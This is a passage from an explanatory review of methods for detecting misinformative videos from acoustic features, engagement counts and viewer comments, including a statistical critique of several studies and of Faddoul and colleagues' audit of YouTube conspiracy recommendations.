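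The voice carried a little information. The acoustic classifier flagged about 48% of the misinformative videos and 32% of the trustworthy ones, whereas useless features would have flagged both at about the same rate. The 16-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, so it is probably not due to chance. However, the researchers tried three acoustic sets and carried forward the best, which somewhat inflates the result. The two larger sets, with 989 and 6,552 features, reached accuracies of only 53.6% and 57.2%.

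It is also unclear what the classifier detected. Besides emotion, a recording contains clues to the speaker's age and sex, the room and the microphone. In videos about prostate cancer, an older man speaking into a cheap microphone at home is more likely to be a patient than a surgeon filmed by a hospital. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favoured patients telling personal stories, which tended to be unscientific, so the classifier may have learned only to tell patients from professionals. If several videos had the same speaker, it could also have recognised the voice. Schuller and colleagues had warned about this problem with randomly divided data, so they trained on recordings of children from one school and tested on recordings of children from another.

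Hou and colleagues conclude that combining the signals works best, because accuracy rose from 72.4% with all the transcript features to 74.4% with all the signals. With 250 videos, that means five more were classified correctly. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy of 74% is about 5 points in either direction, more than twice the 2-point gain.

When two classifiers are run on the same videos, a more sensitive test counts only the videos that one got right and the other got wrong. In the most favourable case, adding sound and counts corrected five mistakes and caused no new ones. A result this one-sided would still occur by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, just above the usual 5% limit. If the additions also caused some new mistakes, which is likely, the evidence is weaker. The researchers report no run that adds only sound or only counts to the transcript, so the five-video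 improvement cannot be attributed to either one.

The paper also overstates its overall improvement. It describes 74% accuracy as a 55% reduction in errors compared with the baseline. The baseline was wrong on 47.2% of the videos and the full classifier on 25.6%, so the reduction is (47.2 − 25.6)/47.2, or 46%. Roughly 55% is the share of errors that remained.

### Newer evidence about voices

Later research has mostly addressed related questions. In *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses*, Chun, Zhang and Lee (2026) argue that fact-checking systems should account for how people speak, since delivery affects whether listeners believe a claim regardless of its truth. They cite work on political debates in which acoustic features helped to identify claims worth checking. Such claims may well be true, so this work does not show that acoustic features can identify false ones. In their own small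 experiment, they scrambled the order of turns in dialogues, which lowered the F1 of a text-only claim checker from 0.714 to 0.704.

Lie detection is the closest older field, but its systems tend to work poorly on datasets they weren't trained on. *SVC 2025* (2025), a competition for systems that detect lies from video and sound, focused on this problem because it remained unsolved.

Newer systems often let a neural network learn its own measurements from the sound, but this makes it harder to tell why accuracy improves, because the network may simply pick up the words. *CLASH* (2026) demonstrated this for sarcasm, where tone of voice ought to matter more than it does for misinformation. It tested Qwen3-Omni, a language model that accepts audio, on altered recordings that kept either the words or the melody and rhythm of the speech. The model detected sarcasm better from the words, by about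 0.14 in AUC. A misinformation study that adds audio to a classifier would need a similar test to show that any improvement comes from the voice.

A more basic difficulty is that many short videos play music over the speech. Zha and Chang (2026), in *Interpreting Multimodal Communication at Scale in Short-Form Video*, measured pitch in 162,965 TikTok videos about social anxiety, but warn that their figures mix voice and music. Other videos contain no speech. ‘Ofanoa, Tu’akoi and colleagues (2025), in *Gout, TikTok and misleading information*, found that 25 of 116 videos had only music or sound effects.

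### Artificial narrators

Hou and colleagues excluded artificial voices. They name this as a limitation because a sizeable share of the misinformative videos they found were animations with automatic narration. ‘Ofanoa and colleagues found an AI-generated voice in 15% of the gout videos. Most of the videos promoting herbal remedies used such a voice, usually with a hopeful tone.

Synthetic narration doesn't reflect a speaker's emotion, because software produces the speech and the uploader can choose whatever voice and mood seem most convincing. The same calm voice can read out a urology guideline or an advertisement for gardenia tea. If the man with the water video used a synthetic voice, the acoustic features would describe that voice and give no information about him.

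Cloned voices also reproduce the sound of a real person whom viewers may trust. *FMNV* (Wang, Qian and Li, 2025) treats synthetic voiceover, meaning generated or cloned speech over unrelated footage, as a separate category of fake news video. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 fact checks of content that was, or might have been, made with AI. In 58 of them, the content misrepresented what prominent politicians had done or thought, most often by imitating them in generated video or audio. *Stolen Faces* (Bridgman, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that put AI voices on the faces of real influencers. From August 2026, the network posted 3,201 videos about the trade war between the United States and Canada that drew 22.1 million views.

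A classifier could treat an artificial voice as a warning sign. This might have worked on the gout videos, but it would also flag accurate videos by people who prefer not to use their own voice. *SpMis* (2024), the first open dataset for misinformation in synthetic speech, defines spoken misinformation as synthetic speech by a particular speaker on a particular topic. Under this definition, whether the speech is artificial matters as much as whether the claim is false.

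Software also has trouble recognising artificial speech reliably. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) tested a detector that had won an earlier comparison and found that it got steadily worse on unfamiliar types of recording and on speech from other years. *Too Emotional to Be Fake?* (2026) tested seven detectors on speech whose emotion changes partway through and found that these changes exposed further weaknesses.

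Uploaders can also disclose synthetic content themselves, as an alternative to detection. According to Google, since October 2024 they have been able to mark realistic altered or synthetic content through the YouTube Data API, which lets outside programs exchange data with YouTube. Programs can read the mark along with the video's other details. But people who use a cloned voice to deceive have little reason to mark it.

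### What engagement counts measure

Hou and colleagues tried engagement counts because an earlier study of 150 prostate cancer videos had found that the less scientific videos tended to attract more engagement. Their six engagement features were views per day since publication, the numbers of comments, likes and dislikes, and the video's length and category. Length and category do not measure engagement, so part of the 61.6% accuracy may be due to them.

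The classifier using this set was right about nearly every video it flagged, but it flagged very few. Its recall of 21% means it found about 25 of the 118 misinformative videos, and the published rate for trustworthy videos implies about 3 false alarms. These counts give a precision of 89%. The published precision of 96% is probably the average of the five cross-validation rounds, in which a round with few flags counts as much as one with many. Both figures depend on fewer than 30 flagged videos.

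Recall is probably low partly because engagement is extremely uneven. One gout video had 399 million of the 427 million views for all the gout videos. The average was 3.7 million, but half the videos had fewer than 37,800. A few misinformative videos with unusually high counts may be easy to separate from the rest, while most videos, misinformative or not, have similar, much lower counts.

Counts also depend on how long a video has been online and how many people have had the chance to watch it. If one video gets 1,000 likes from 20,000 views in ten days and another gets 1,000 likes from a million views in five years, viewers have responded to them very differently, but the like counts are the same. Hou and colleagues divided only the views by the video's age and used raw totals for likes, dislikes and comments. A daily rate is also imperfect because, if most people watch a video in its first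 weeks, the rate keeps falling afterwards even though the content hasn't changed. The size of the channel's audience and the platform's recommendations affect the numbers too.

Testart Aguirre, Ilies and Hudon (2026), in *Child and Adolescent Mental Health Misinformation on TikTok*, adjusted for some of this. They divided likes, comments, favourites and shares by the number of days since upload, and took logarithms so that a few viral videos would not dominate. Their logistic regression also used the video's length, number of hashtags and topic, and whether the presenter claimed professional credentials. The regression found 14 of the 21 videos with misinformation but wrongly flagged 29 of the other 101, so its precision was 33%. Its AUC was 0.70 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.82).

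This is the reverse of the high precision and low recall in the prostate cancer study. The difference is partly due to training. Because misinformation was rare in their data, Testart Aguirre and colleagues gave each misinformative video about five times the weight of any other, which encourages a classifier to flag more videos. Topic may also explain much of the result. Eleven of the 21 misinformative videos were about autism, and autism was among the topics most strongly associated with misinformation in the model. No test used the counts alone, so their contribution is unknown.

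The relation between engagement and misinformation also varies by topic. In the data for *Misinformation Detection on YouTube Using Video Captions*, neutral videos generally had more views, likes and dislikes than the others. On chemtrails, however, misinformative videos had more comments than neutral ones. A classifier that had learned from another topic to treat many comments as a sign that a video is not misinformative would be wrong on chemtrails.

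Even a dependable pattern would come too late for many decisions, because YouTube often removes videos when there is still hardly anything to count. The same paper cites a YouTube estimate for the first quarter of 2021, when the platform deleted more than nine million videos, most of them after automatic flagging. YouTube removed about 67% of the automatically flagged videos before they had ten views.

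### The loss of public dislike counts

Among these counts, only dislikes directly measured disapproval. Many comments can mean enthusiasm or outrage, and views only show that people started watching. But outsiders could also manipulate dislikes. On 10 November 2021, as Quartz reported, YouTube announced that it would hide dislike counts from the public. YouTube said it wanted to discourage coordinated campaigns to drive up a video's dislikes, which disproportionately affected small channels. In an experiment, people had been less likely to take part in such attacks when they could not see the count.

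The dislike button remains, and creators can still see their own totals. Outside researchers lost access to dislike counts a month after the announcement. According to Google, the YouTube Data API has returned these counts only to a video's owner since 13 December 2021. Developers could apply for an exemption if they needed the counts and did not display them publicly. Google's list of later changes, which extends to August 2026, does not include a reversal.

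An outside team repeating the prostate cancer study today would therefore have to do without dislike counts, one of the six items. The effect on accuracy is unknown, because Hou and colleagues did not test the items separately. Reusing an old classifier would be riskier than training a new one, because the old one needs a dislike count as input. Hou and colleagues entered a zero when comments were disabled, as they were on 14 videos, but doing the same for missing dislikes would make every new video look as if nobody disliked it. YouTube still has the dislike counts, so its own classifiers may be unaffected.

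View counts are still public, but YouTube has changed how it counts views. Since 31 March 2025, it has counted a view of a Short (a short vertical video) as soon as the video starts or replays, with no minimum watching time. In August 2026, Google announced that public view counts for all formats would work this way, including for videos that start automatically or when a viewer holds the pointer over them. A video can now collect more views from the same audience than it would have in 2019, and a classifier trained on the old counts would treat the increase as greater popularity.

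## Using what viewers write in the comments

The text of the comments, unlike their number, can show whether viewers were enthusiastic or outraged. It has often been the most useful input in studies that tested it. For example, comments account for 52% of the weight in Faddoul and colleagues' combined classifier.

### Why comments are informative

Viewers who believe a video repeat its claims in the comments and add to them. Under the water video, one viewer might write that the town tried the same thing with the school milk, and another that the mayor only drinks bottled water. Such comments can state a conspiracy theory more openly than a carefully worded title.

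Sceptics often post corrections soon after a misleading post appears. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied 2.2 million comments on 1,841 misleading posts. Each post had received a community note, a correction that volunteers write and X displays once raters from different groups agree on it. The researchers trained a language model to find comments that challenged the post and gave a reason or evidence, and about 15% qualified. By this count, 99.4% of the posts had a fact-checking comment before anyone wrote a note. The median delay was 0.1 hours for the first such comment and 9.7 hours for the note.

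The speed of these corrections is probably exaggerated. The model's published accuracy and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of ordinary comments as corrections. The posts had about 1,200 comments each, so the model would soon make this mistake under almost any of them. Two other results are harder to attribute to such errors. Posts with a displayed note had significantly more fact-checking comments than posts without one. The researchers also found 1,734 comments that linked to fact-checking websites, and about half of these appeared before the first note. It is unknown whether viewers correct videos as quickly as posts, though posts with images or video attracted more fact-checking comments than plain-text posts.

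Even comments that neither repeat nor dispute a claim can be informative, because a video's viewers are not a random sample of the public. *YouTube Chatter* (Heydari, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared YouTube channels using ratings from Media Bias Fact Check, a website that evaluates news sources. Channels in its conspiracy, pseudoscience and questionable-source categories had about 8.3 times as many comments per view as apolitical and pro-science channels, and 11 times as many replies. Politics, rather than misinformation, may explain much of this gap, since the ratio for comments was still 7.5 for a wider group that included channels rated simply as left- or right-biased.

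Wang, Li and Rajtmajer (2024) found in *Inside the echo chamber* that Twitter users in like-minded communities used more words that signal group identity, such as references to "us" and "them", when they discussed misinformation.

Commenters are not especially good judges of truth. *Social Correction on Social Media* (2025) found in an experiment that participants were no better at telling true claims from false ones when they commented on them, and were more inclined to believe the claims they commented on. A classifier that uses comments therefore relies on misinformative and accurate videos attracting different commenters, which can happen even if few of them have checked the claims.

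### Vocabulary, stance and conspiratorial share

Suppose 100 people comment on the water video. The simplest way to use their comments is to join them into one long text and weight its words by tf-idf, as if it were a second transcript. Researchers only have to label the videos, not the comments. The classifier can pick up any word that helps, including ones nobody would have thought of. But it may also learn the name of a presenter or a town, which is useless for videos about anything else.

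Another approach is to measure stance, meaning whether each commenter agrees with the video. Comments such as "thank you for this" and "what nonsense" mean much the same whatever the video's topic. But they also appear under debunking videos, so stance alone doesn't show whether a video is misinformative. Some viewers thank the person who refutes the water rumour in the same words that others use to thank the man who started it, and people who believe the rumour call the refutation nonsense.

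The conspiratorial share, which is the fraction of comments that assert a conspiracy theory, avoids this ambiguity. If 22 of 100 comments claim a plot, the share is 0.22. "They put it in the water to keep us quiet" counts as conspiratorial under either video, although its author agrees with one and disagrees with the other. The share will separate the two videos if believers are more common under the first. To measure it, someone first has to label a sample of comments and train a classifier on them.

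Faddoul and colleagues chose something in between. They scored each comment separately by its words and used the median score for the video.

### The share of conspiratorial comments under COVID-19 videos

Medina Serrano, Papakyriakopoulos and Hegelich (2020), in *NLP-based Feature Extraction for the Detection of COVID-19 Misinformation Videos on YouTube*, introduced the conspiratorial share of a video's comments as an input for classifying the video. They began with more than 85 million posts about the coronavirus from Reddit, Facebook and Twitter, written between January and April 2020, and kept those that mentioned biological weapons or a man-made virus. These posts linked to 1,672 different YouTube videos, a tenth of which YouTube had already blocked.

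The researchers watched the rest. They labelled a video as misinformation if it presented it as certain that the virus was a man-made bioweapon or that 5G caused the disease. They labelled it as factual if it debunked such theories or presented scientific results on the origin of the virus. They left out all other videos, as well as any that were not in English or had 20 comments or fewer. This left 113 misinformation videos with 32,273 comments and 67 factual videos with 119,294 comments.

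They then labeled a random 10% of the comments on the misinformation videos, about 3,200, for whether each one expressed agreement, as in "save and share this video before YouTube puts it down", and whether it asserted a conspiracy theory. A question such as "could it be a bioweapon?" did not count as an assertion. They found agreement in 12.5% of the comments and conspiracy theories in 19.7%, but both in only 2.2%. Believers evidently tend either to praise a video or to continue its argument, and these two kinds of comment use largely different words.

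RoBERTa was then fine-tuned on 80% of the labelled comments and tested on the rest. It reached a micro F1 of 86.7% for conspiracy theories and 93.9% for agreement. Micro F1 is the same as accuracy for a yes-or-no label, and a majority-class baseline that always answered "no" would have been about 80% accurate for conspiracy theories and 87% for agreement. RoBERTa therefore made roughly a third fewer errors than the baseline on conspiracy theories and half as many on agreement.

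Medina Serrano and colleagues used this model to label the remaining comments on both kinds of video, then calculated the shares of conspiratorial and agreeing comments for each video. Only the conspiratorial share differed clearly between misinformation and factual videos. The lack of a clear difference in agreement would be expected if viewers also praise debunking videos.

A comment classifier that makes many mistakes can still produce a useful share. Let s be the true share of conspiratorial comments, r the comment classifier's recall and f its false-alarm rate. The measured share m is then, on average,

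m = r × s + f × (1 − s)

If recall is 70% and the false-alarm rate is 10%, a video with a true share of 20% gets a measured share of 22%, and a video with a true share of 5% gets 13%. The errors shrink the gap from 15 percentage points to 9, but the order stays the same. This only holds if recall and the false-alarm rate are similar for all videos and each video has enough comments. With a measured share of around 20%, chance typically shifts the result by about 9 percentage points for 20 comments and 4 for 100.

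### From comments to a verdict on the video

For the final step, the researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the videos: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The inputs were the conspiratorial share, the tf-idf weights of the words in the title, and those of the words in the first 100 comments. The table gives the accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation:

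| Input | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 62.7% | 62.7% | 62.7% |
| Conspiratorial share | 62.7% | 81.1% | 72.2% |
| Comment words | 66.7% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Title and share | 64.4% | 77.7% | 82.2% |
| Comment words and share | 73.3% | 89.4% | 84.4% |
| All three | 73.3% | 84.4% | 82.7% |

The titles alone gave the right label 62.7% of the time, no better than labelling every video as misinformation. With the support vector machine, the share alone classified about 146 of the 180 videos correctly, the comment words 151, and the two together 161. Adding the title to both lowered the number to 152.

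A single number, the share of a video's comments that are conspiratorial, did nearly as well as the words of 100 comments. A linear support vector machine with one input can only choose a cut-off, so this classifier labels a video as misinformation if the share is above a certain level. Logistic regression could have found such a rule too, but did no better than the baseline. The most likely reason is that standard software penalizes large weights, and a share is such a small number that it needs a large weight.

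A separate Bayesian analysis, which estimates a range of plausible values for each weight, supports this explanation. In a logistic regression with the share of conspiratorial comments and ten words from the titles, the share's estimated weight was 28, with a 98% interval from 18 to 40. If the share runs from 0 to 1, as the size of the weight suggests, a rise of 10 percentage points multiplies the odds of misinformation by e^2.8, or about 16. None of the title words had a weight clearly different from zero.

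The same analysis showed that comment words contain information that the share does not. In a model with the share and ten comment words, "god" pointed towards misinformation, while "covid19" and "lab" pointed towards factual videos. Mentioning God does not make a comment conspiratorial, so this association probably reflects who was watching. The name "amir" was also among the ten words that the support vector machine relied on most, although its effect in the Bayesian model was uncertain. Its presence suggests that the classifier had partly learned to recognise particular speakers or channels.

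### How far to trust the 89%

With 180 videos, an accuracy of 89.4% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, which still leaves it far above the baseline. The gain from adding the share to the comment words is less certain, because it comes to ten videos. Chance is a very unlikely explanation if the share corrected ten mistakes and caused none, but if it corrected 20 and caused ten, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The paper does not report these counts. The 89.4% is also the best of 18 results in the table, so it is probably somewhat too high.

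Medina Serrano and colleagues did not tune the settings of their video classifiers because they had no separate test set. They used cross-validation, but the test videos were not fully held out, because they had trained RoBERTa on comments from the misinformation videos before dividing the videos into ten parts. The training data included an average of about 23 comments from each misinformation video and none from the factual ones. People in one thread answer each other and repeat the same names and phrases, so RoBERTa may have detected conspiratorial comments more easily in threads that were partly in its training data. That would raise the measured share of comments that were conspiratorial for the misinformation videos only.

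Because of the one-sided training, nobody measured how well RoBERTa works on comments under factual videos either. Its recall and false-alarm rate may differ there, and by the formula for the measured share, such a difference could widen or narrow the gap between the two kinds of video. A cleaner experiment would set some videos aside first, train the comment model on threads from the others, and include threads from factual videos.

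The selection of videos also made the task easier. All of them dealt with one subject over four months, and the researchers excluded every video that was neither clearly misinformation nor clearly factual, including those that only raised doubts about the origin of the virus. A platform would have to classify these too. The study doesn't show whether a cut-off that works for bioweapon theories would work for videos about vaccines or the moon landings.

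The best classifier was still right for 85.5% of the videos with fewer than 100 comments, and the researchers conclude that their method is suitable for early detection. The result is encouraging, but this conclusion has two problems. Misinformation videos had 286 comments on average and factual ones 1,780, so misinformation was probably more common among the videos with few comments. Always answering "misinformation" would then have been right for more than 62.7% of them, and the paper doesn't report by how much the classifier beat this baseline. A video that never attracts many comments also differs from a popular video in its first hour, when viewers may be mostly subscribers. Testing early detection would require the comments in the order they arrived.

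The share has practical advantages. People can label a comment much faster than a video, and a platform could update the share as comments come in by keeping a running count, without storing the text. But *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) objects that outsiders can change the share just as easily, because they can alter the comments while the video stays the same.

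### Weaker signals in a larger collection

*Linguistic Signals under Misinformation and Fact-Checking* (Jiang and Wilson, 2018) analysed 2.6 million comments on 5,303 Facebook, Twitter and YouTube posts that the fact-checking organisations Snopes and PolitiFact had rated. The falser the post, the more often commenters used words such as "fake", and the more they swore and used emoji. Jiang and Wilson conclude that these signals can help to detect misinformation, but Medina Serrano and colleagues write that the study found comments to be no strong signal. It is the only earlier study they name that used comments to identify misinformation.

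A signal can be statistically significant in millions of comments and still be too weak to classify a single post. Jiang, Metzger and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and Measuring Expressed (Dis)belief in (Mis)information*, returned to the same comments and measured their stance. They first had people label 6,809 tweets replying to 18 fact-checked claims, and fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise belief and disbelief. They then applied it to the large collection, leaving out comments written after the fact-check appeared:

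| Rating of the claim | Comments expressing disbelief | Comments expressing belief |
|---|---|---|
| True | 12% | 26% |
| Mixed | 14% | 21% |
| False | 15% | 20% |

Belief and disbelief both change in the expected direction, but only slightly. Out of 100 comments, about 15 would express disbelief if the claim were false and 12 if it were true, and chance alone typically shifts such a count by three or four. The differences between individual claims are much larger. Across the 18 claims in the labelled sample, disbelief ranged from 0% to 62% and belief from 3% to 91%. A video's score on either measure would therefore be weak evidence of whether its claims are true.

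The true difference in disbelief may be larger than the table suggests. Jiang and colleagues set their threshold so that false alarms and misses would cancel out on a set of tweets in which 35% expressed disbelief. When disbelief is rarer, there are more false alarms than misses. If the error rates from their test carried over, the measured 12% and 15% would correspond to true shares of roughly 3% and 7%. A detector could still use only the measured shares, though a better stance classifier might extract more information from the same comments.

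Jiang and colleagues think partisanship is the most likely reason true claims meet so much suspicion, since people doubt what the other side says whether or not it is true. Most of the fact-checks concerned politics, so the gap between disbelief in false claims and in true ones might be larger for health or science. In *From Dark to Light*, a related paper by the same group, Metzger, Flanagin and colleagues (2021) emphasise that people often disbelieve misinformation on social media. But for detection, it matters more that they disbelieve true claims nearly as often.

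Individual words are an even weaker guide than stance. Comments that express disbelief contain more words like "lie" and "fake", but many contain none. For example, someone who asks what kind of forest management could possibly prevent fires expresses disbelief without using any such word. Classifiers that counted words from predefined categories reached an F1 of about 0.6 for disbelief, compared with about 0.8 for RoBERTa. The categories came partly from the word list Jiang and Wilson built for their study, so their signals were probably weak partly because of the method.

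After a fact-check appeared, disbelief in false claims rose by 5 percentage points, more than the 3-point difference between true and false claims beforehand. Without a fact-check, disbelief rose by less than half a point per year. A classifier trained on comments collected months later may therefore be partly detecting that a claim has already been fact-checked.

These findings are compatible with the COVID-19 study, because the two groups measured different things in very different data. Jiang and Wilson's posts covered every subject that Snopes and PolitiFact had dealt with, and less than a third of the comments came from YouTube. Many of the false claims were ordinary political errors, such as a wrong statistic. Hardly anyone would respond to one of those with a conspiracy theory, so the conspiratorial share of comments would be close to zero for true and false claims alike. Medina Serrano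 and colleagues compared confident conspiracy videos with factual videos on the same subject, which is about as favourable a test of this measure as possible. Their finding on agreement fits the small differences in belief that Jiang and colleagues measured.

The conspiratorial share is therefore best suited to detecting conspiracy videos. It would probably fail on the prostate cancer videos studied by Hou and colleagues, where viewers can praise turmeric without accusing anyone.

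### Recognising conspiratorial comments with newer models

The share is only as accurate as the model that labels the comments, and such models have improved since 2020. In his doctoral thesis, *Identifying Online Conspiracy Theories*, Dubinko (2025) labelled more than 7,300 YouTube comments about the 2023 wildfires on the Hawaiian island of Maui, which prompted many conspiracy theories. He compared large language models given only a prompt, fine-tuned transformers, and older classifiers that used word counts and psychological word categories.

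The language models did best, with an F1 of up to 0.880. A hybrid method also beat the fine-tuned transformers. It used one of Google's models to turn each comment into a list of numbers and passed these to XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Adding separate measures of sentiment and emotion did not consistently help, probably because the numbers from the large models already contain this information.

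Dubinko classified single comments rather than using them to judge videos, so his F1 of 0.880 is not comparable with the 89.4% for the COVID-19 videos. His result also covers only one event, and the models might do worse on theories with a different vocabulary. Still, it suggests that researchers could now measure the share of conspiratorial comments without labelling thousands of comments for training. That would remove the overlap between training comments and test videos that weakens the COVID-19 study.

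Liaw and colleagues' YouNICon dataset already has the data for a broader test. It includes viewers' comments, and its harmless and conspiracy videos come from the same kind of channel, so they have similar audiences. If the share of conspiratorial comments still distinguished the two kinds of video, it would have to reflect what is in the videos and not merely who watches the channel.

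## Combining the signals: a conspiracy classifier used to audit YouTube

A detector can combine several signals early or late. In early combination, a single classifier learns from all the signals at once, as in the study by Hou and colleagues. In late combination, each signal has its own classifier, and a final formula merges their scores.

Early combination can use relationships between signals, such as a transcript word that is suspicious only if viewers repeat it. A late formula that adds up scores can't use these relationships, but it has only a few weights to learn, so it needs fewer labelled videos. The weights also show how much each signal counts.

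Faddoul and colleagues built a classifier that combines its signals late. They used it to check whether YouTube kept its January 2019 promise to recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. YouTube's examples were fake miracle cures, the flat Earth and false claims about events such as the 11 September attacks. The researchers had to judge up to a thousand videos a day for more than a year.

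### Four modules

The researchers started with 200 conspiracy videos found through the message board 4chan, three Reddit communities and a book that lists such videos. They added 200 random YouTube videos, after removing any that might be conspiratorial. Whenever the classifier obviously mislabeled a video during the analysis, they added it to the training set with the right label. They ended up with 542 conspiracy videos and 568 others, which makes 1,110, though the paper elsewhere gives a total of 1,095.

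Each video goes through four separate classifiers, or modules:

- The transcript module scores the spoken words.
- The snippet module scores the title, description and tags.
- The comment module scores each of the top 200 comments separately, leaving out replies, and takes the median, which a few unusual comments barely move.
- The tone module measures how viewers write, whatever they are writing about.

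The first three use fastText, which can classify texts as well as produce word vectors. It represents a text by its words and short word sequences, compresses these into a shorter list of numbers, and computes a probability from a weighted sum of those numbers.

The words that best separated the two classes in training suggest what these modules learned. In comments, "illuminati", "hoax", "satanic" and "they" pointed towards a conspiracy video, as did "all" and "nothing" in transcripts. Faddoul and colleagues attribute the effect of "they" to the story of "they against us". Words in comments that pointed the other way included "cute", "dog", "game" and "food". Part of the task was therefore easy, since a random YouTube video is often about pets or games. Recommendations from news channels probably include fewer such videos.

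The tone module relies on Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments automatically. It rates each comment for toxicity, spam, threats, profanity, incoherence, lack of substance and inflammatory language. For 200 comments, this makes 1,400 scores, which the researchers reduced to 35 numbers per video:

- the median of each property (7 numbers)
- the standard deviation of each property (7)
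- the median product of each pair of properties (7 × 6 / 2 = 21)

The products contain information that the separate medians lack. Threat multiplied by profanity is high only when the same comment is both threatening and profane, so it stays low if half the viewers swear and the other half make threats. A logistic regression turns the 35 numbers into a probability.

### From four outputs to one score

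A final logistic regression combines the four outputs, but it can't learn its weights from the same videos as the modules. A module that has overfitted to its training videos scores them almost perfectly, so the regression would give it far too much weight. Faddoul and colleagues therefore trained the modules on a random 60% of the labelled videos, about 657, and the regression on the modules' scores for the other 438. They repeated this with 100 different splits and averaged the regression weights.

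Before the final step, the classifier standardises each module's outputs by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If videos' median comment scores average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20, a video with a median score of 0.60 gets (0.60 − 0.50)/0.20, or +0.5. Standardising puts the modules on the same scale, so that their weights are comparable. A video without a transcript gets a 0 for that module, which is the average after standardising, so its verdict depends on the other modules.

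The formula is

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

where x₁ to x₄ are the standardised outputs, w₁ to w₄ their weights and b a constant. As in any logistic regression, the score is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Faddoul and colleagues published only the relative weights: 52% for comments, 22% for the snippet, 14% for the transcript and 12% for tone. The following calculation for the water video assumes that the weights add up to 4 and that b is 0. The outputs are invented.

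| Module | Standardised output | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | +0.5 | 2.08 | +1.04 |
| Snippet | +0.5 | 0.88 | +0.44 |
| Transcript | +1.5 | 0.56 | +0.84 |
| Comment tone | −0.5 | 0.48 | −0.24 |
| Sum (z) | | | 2.08 |

A z of 2.08 gives a score of 0.89, so the classifier flags the video. Without a transcript, z would be 1.24 and the score 0.78. In this example, the man's speech is by far the most unusual part of his video, but the mildly suspicious comments add more to the sum than the speech does.

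The comment and tone modules both use what viewers write, so comments account for 64% of the weight and the uploader's words for only 36%. One possible reason is that the median of 200 scores is steadier than a single score for a title or a speech.

But the weights don't measure how much accuracy each module adds. When two modules usually agree, the regression can shift weight from one to the other and hardly change the verdicts. An ablation, which repeats the test with one module removed, would show how much accuracy the classifier loses without comments, but Faddoul and colleagues don't report one.

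### The test on 340 videos

To test the classifier, the researchers labelled 340 new videos by hand, chosen at random but with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, precision was 78% and recall 86%, for an F1 of 0.82.

A simple random sample of 340 videos would have contained only a few with high scores, because most recommended videos are harmless and probably score close to 0. Spreading the sample evenly across the scores puts about 34 videos in each tenth of the scale, which is enough to draw a calibration plot showing what share of the videos at each score were conspiratorial. If a classifier is well calibrated, 70% of the videos that score 0.7 are conspiracy videos. Faddoul and colleagues found that theirs came close to this, with small fluctuations, but with 34 videos, the margin of error for a share of 70% is about 15 percentage points.

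The published rates also suggest that the scores below 0.5 were too high. About 170 videos scored above 0.5, and at 78% precision, about 133 of them were conspiratorial. If those were 86% of all the conspiracy videos, about 22 more were among the 170 videos with lower scores. That is 13% of the lower-scoring videos, but with perfect calibration the share would have been about 25%. This error did not affect the audit, because the researchers counted only videos that scored above 0.5.

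With even sampling, precision and recall apply only to this artificial mix. Recall was probably lower among real recommendations, because a very large number of low-scoring videos can include many conspiracy videos even if each is unlikely to be one. Suppose 500 of 10,000 videos score above 0.5 and 390 of these are conspiratorial. If 2% of the other 9,500 are also conspiratorial, the classifier misses 190, and its recall is 390/580, or 67%.

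Debunking videos were a known source of false alarms because debunkers use the words "hoax" and "truth", which the classifier treated as signs of conspiracy when they appeared in a snippet. Faddoul and colleagues corrected for them by counting each flagged video in proportion to its score, so a video with a score of 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a conspiracy video. This works on average as long as the mix of videos stays similar. If YouTube had started to recommend more debunking videos in 2019, the classifier could have counted some of that improvement as an increase in conspiracy content.

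### Eight million recommendations

The audit covered the "watch-next" recommendations, the videos that YouTube lines up to play after the current one. The researchers began with the 250 English-language channels that had the most subscribers and followed recommendations until they had 12,000 channels. From these they selected 1,146 news and information channels. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, their program took the latest video from each channel, collected the first 20 recommendations, and kept the 1,000 videos that YouTube had recommended most often. This produced more than 8 million recommendations over 15 months.

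The main measure, the raw frequency, is the estimated share of recommendations that lead to conspiracy videos. If 40 of 1,000 recommendations lead to videos scored 0.9, 20 lead to videos scored 0.6, and the rest lead to videos scored below 0.5, the raw frequency is (40 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.6)/1,000, or 4.8%. A second measure, the weighted frequency, gives more weight to recommendations that appear beside popular videos, since more people see them.

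At the end of 2018, the raw frequency reached almost 10% and the weighted frequency about 6%. From April 2019 the raw frequency fell steadily, to a low of 3% around the beginning of June. Faddoul and colleagues consider this mostly consistent with YouTube's own figures of a 50% fall in watch time by June and a 70% fall by December. But the weighted frequency rose again after May 2019, and by early 2020 it was only 40% below its level when YouTube announced the changes.

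Faddoul and colleagues suggest three possible explanations for the rebound but do not test them. Creators may have learned how YouTube's moderation worked and found ways around it. YouTube may have replaced manual moderation with an automatic system, or it may have relaxed its criteria because viewers were dissatisfied or watched less.

In the paper's data, the ten channels with the most conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 fell from more than 20% of the total to less than 0.5% afterwards, while five others, including Fox News and Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. The researchers think YouTube was mainly making decisions about whole channels and may have exempted some of the large ones. Large broadcasters probably weren't disguising their videos to get past a filter, so disguised videos are unlikely to account for much of this increase. The classifier may also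 have contributed, because it gave the most weight to comments, and a television documentary about the pyramids can attract many comments about aliens without promoting a conspiracy theory.

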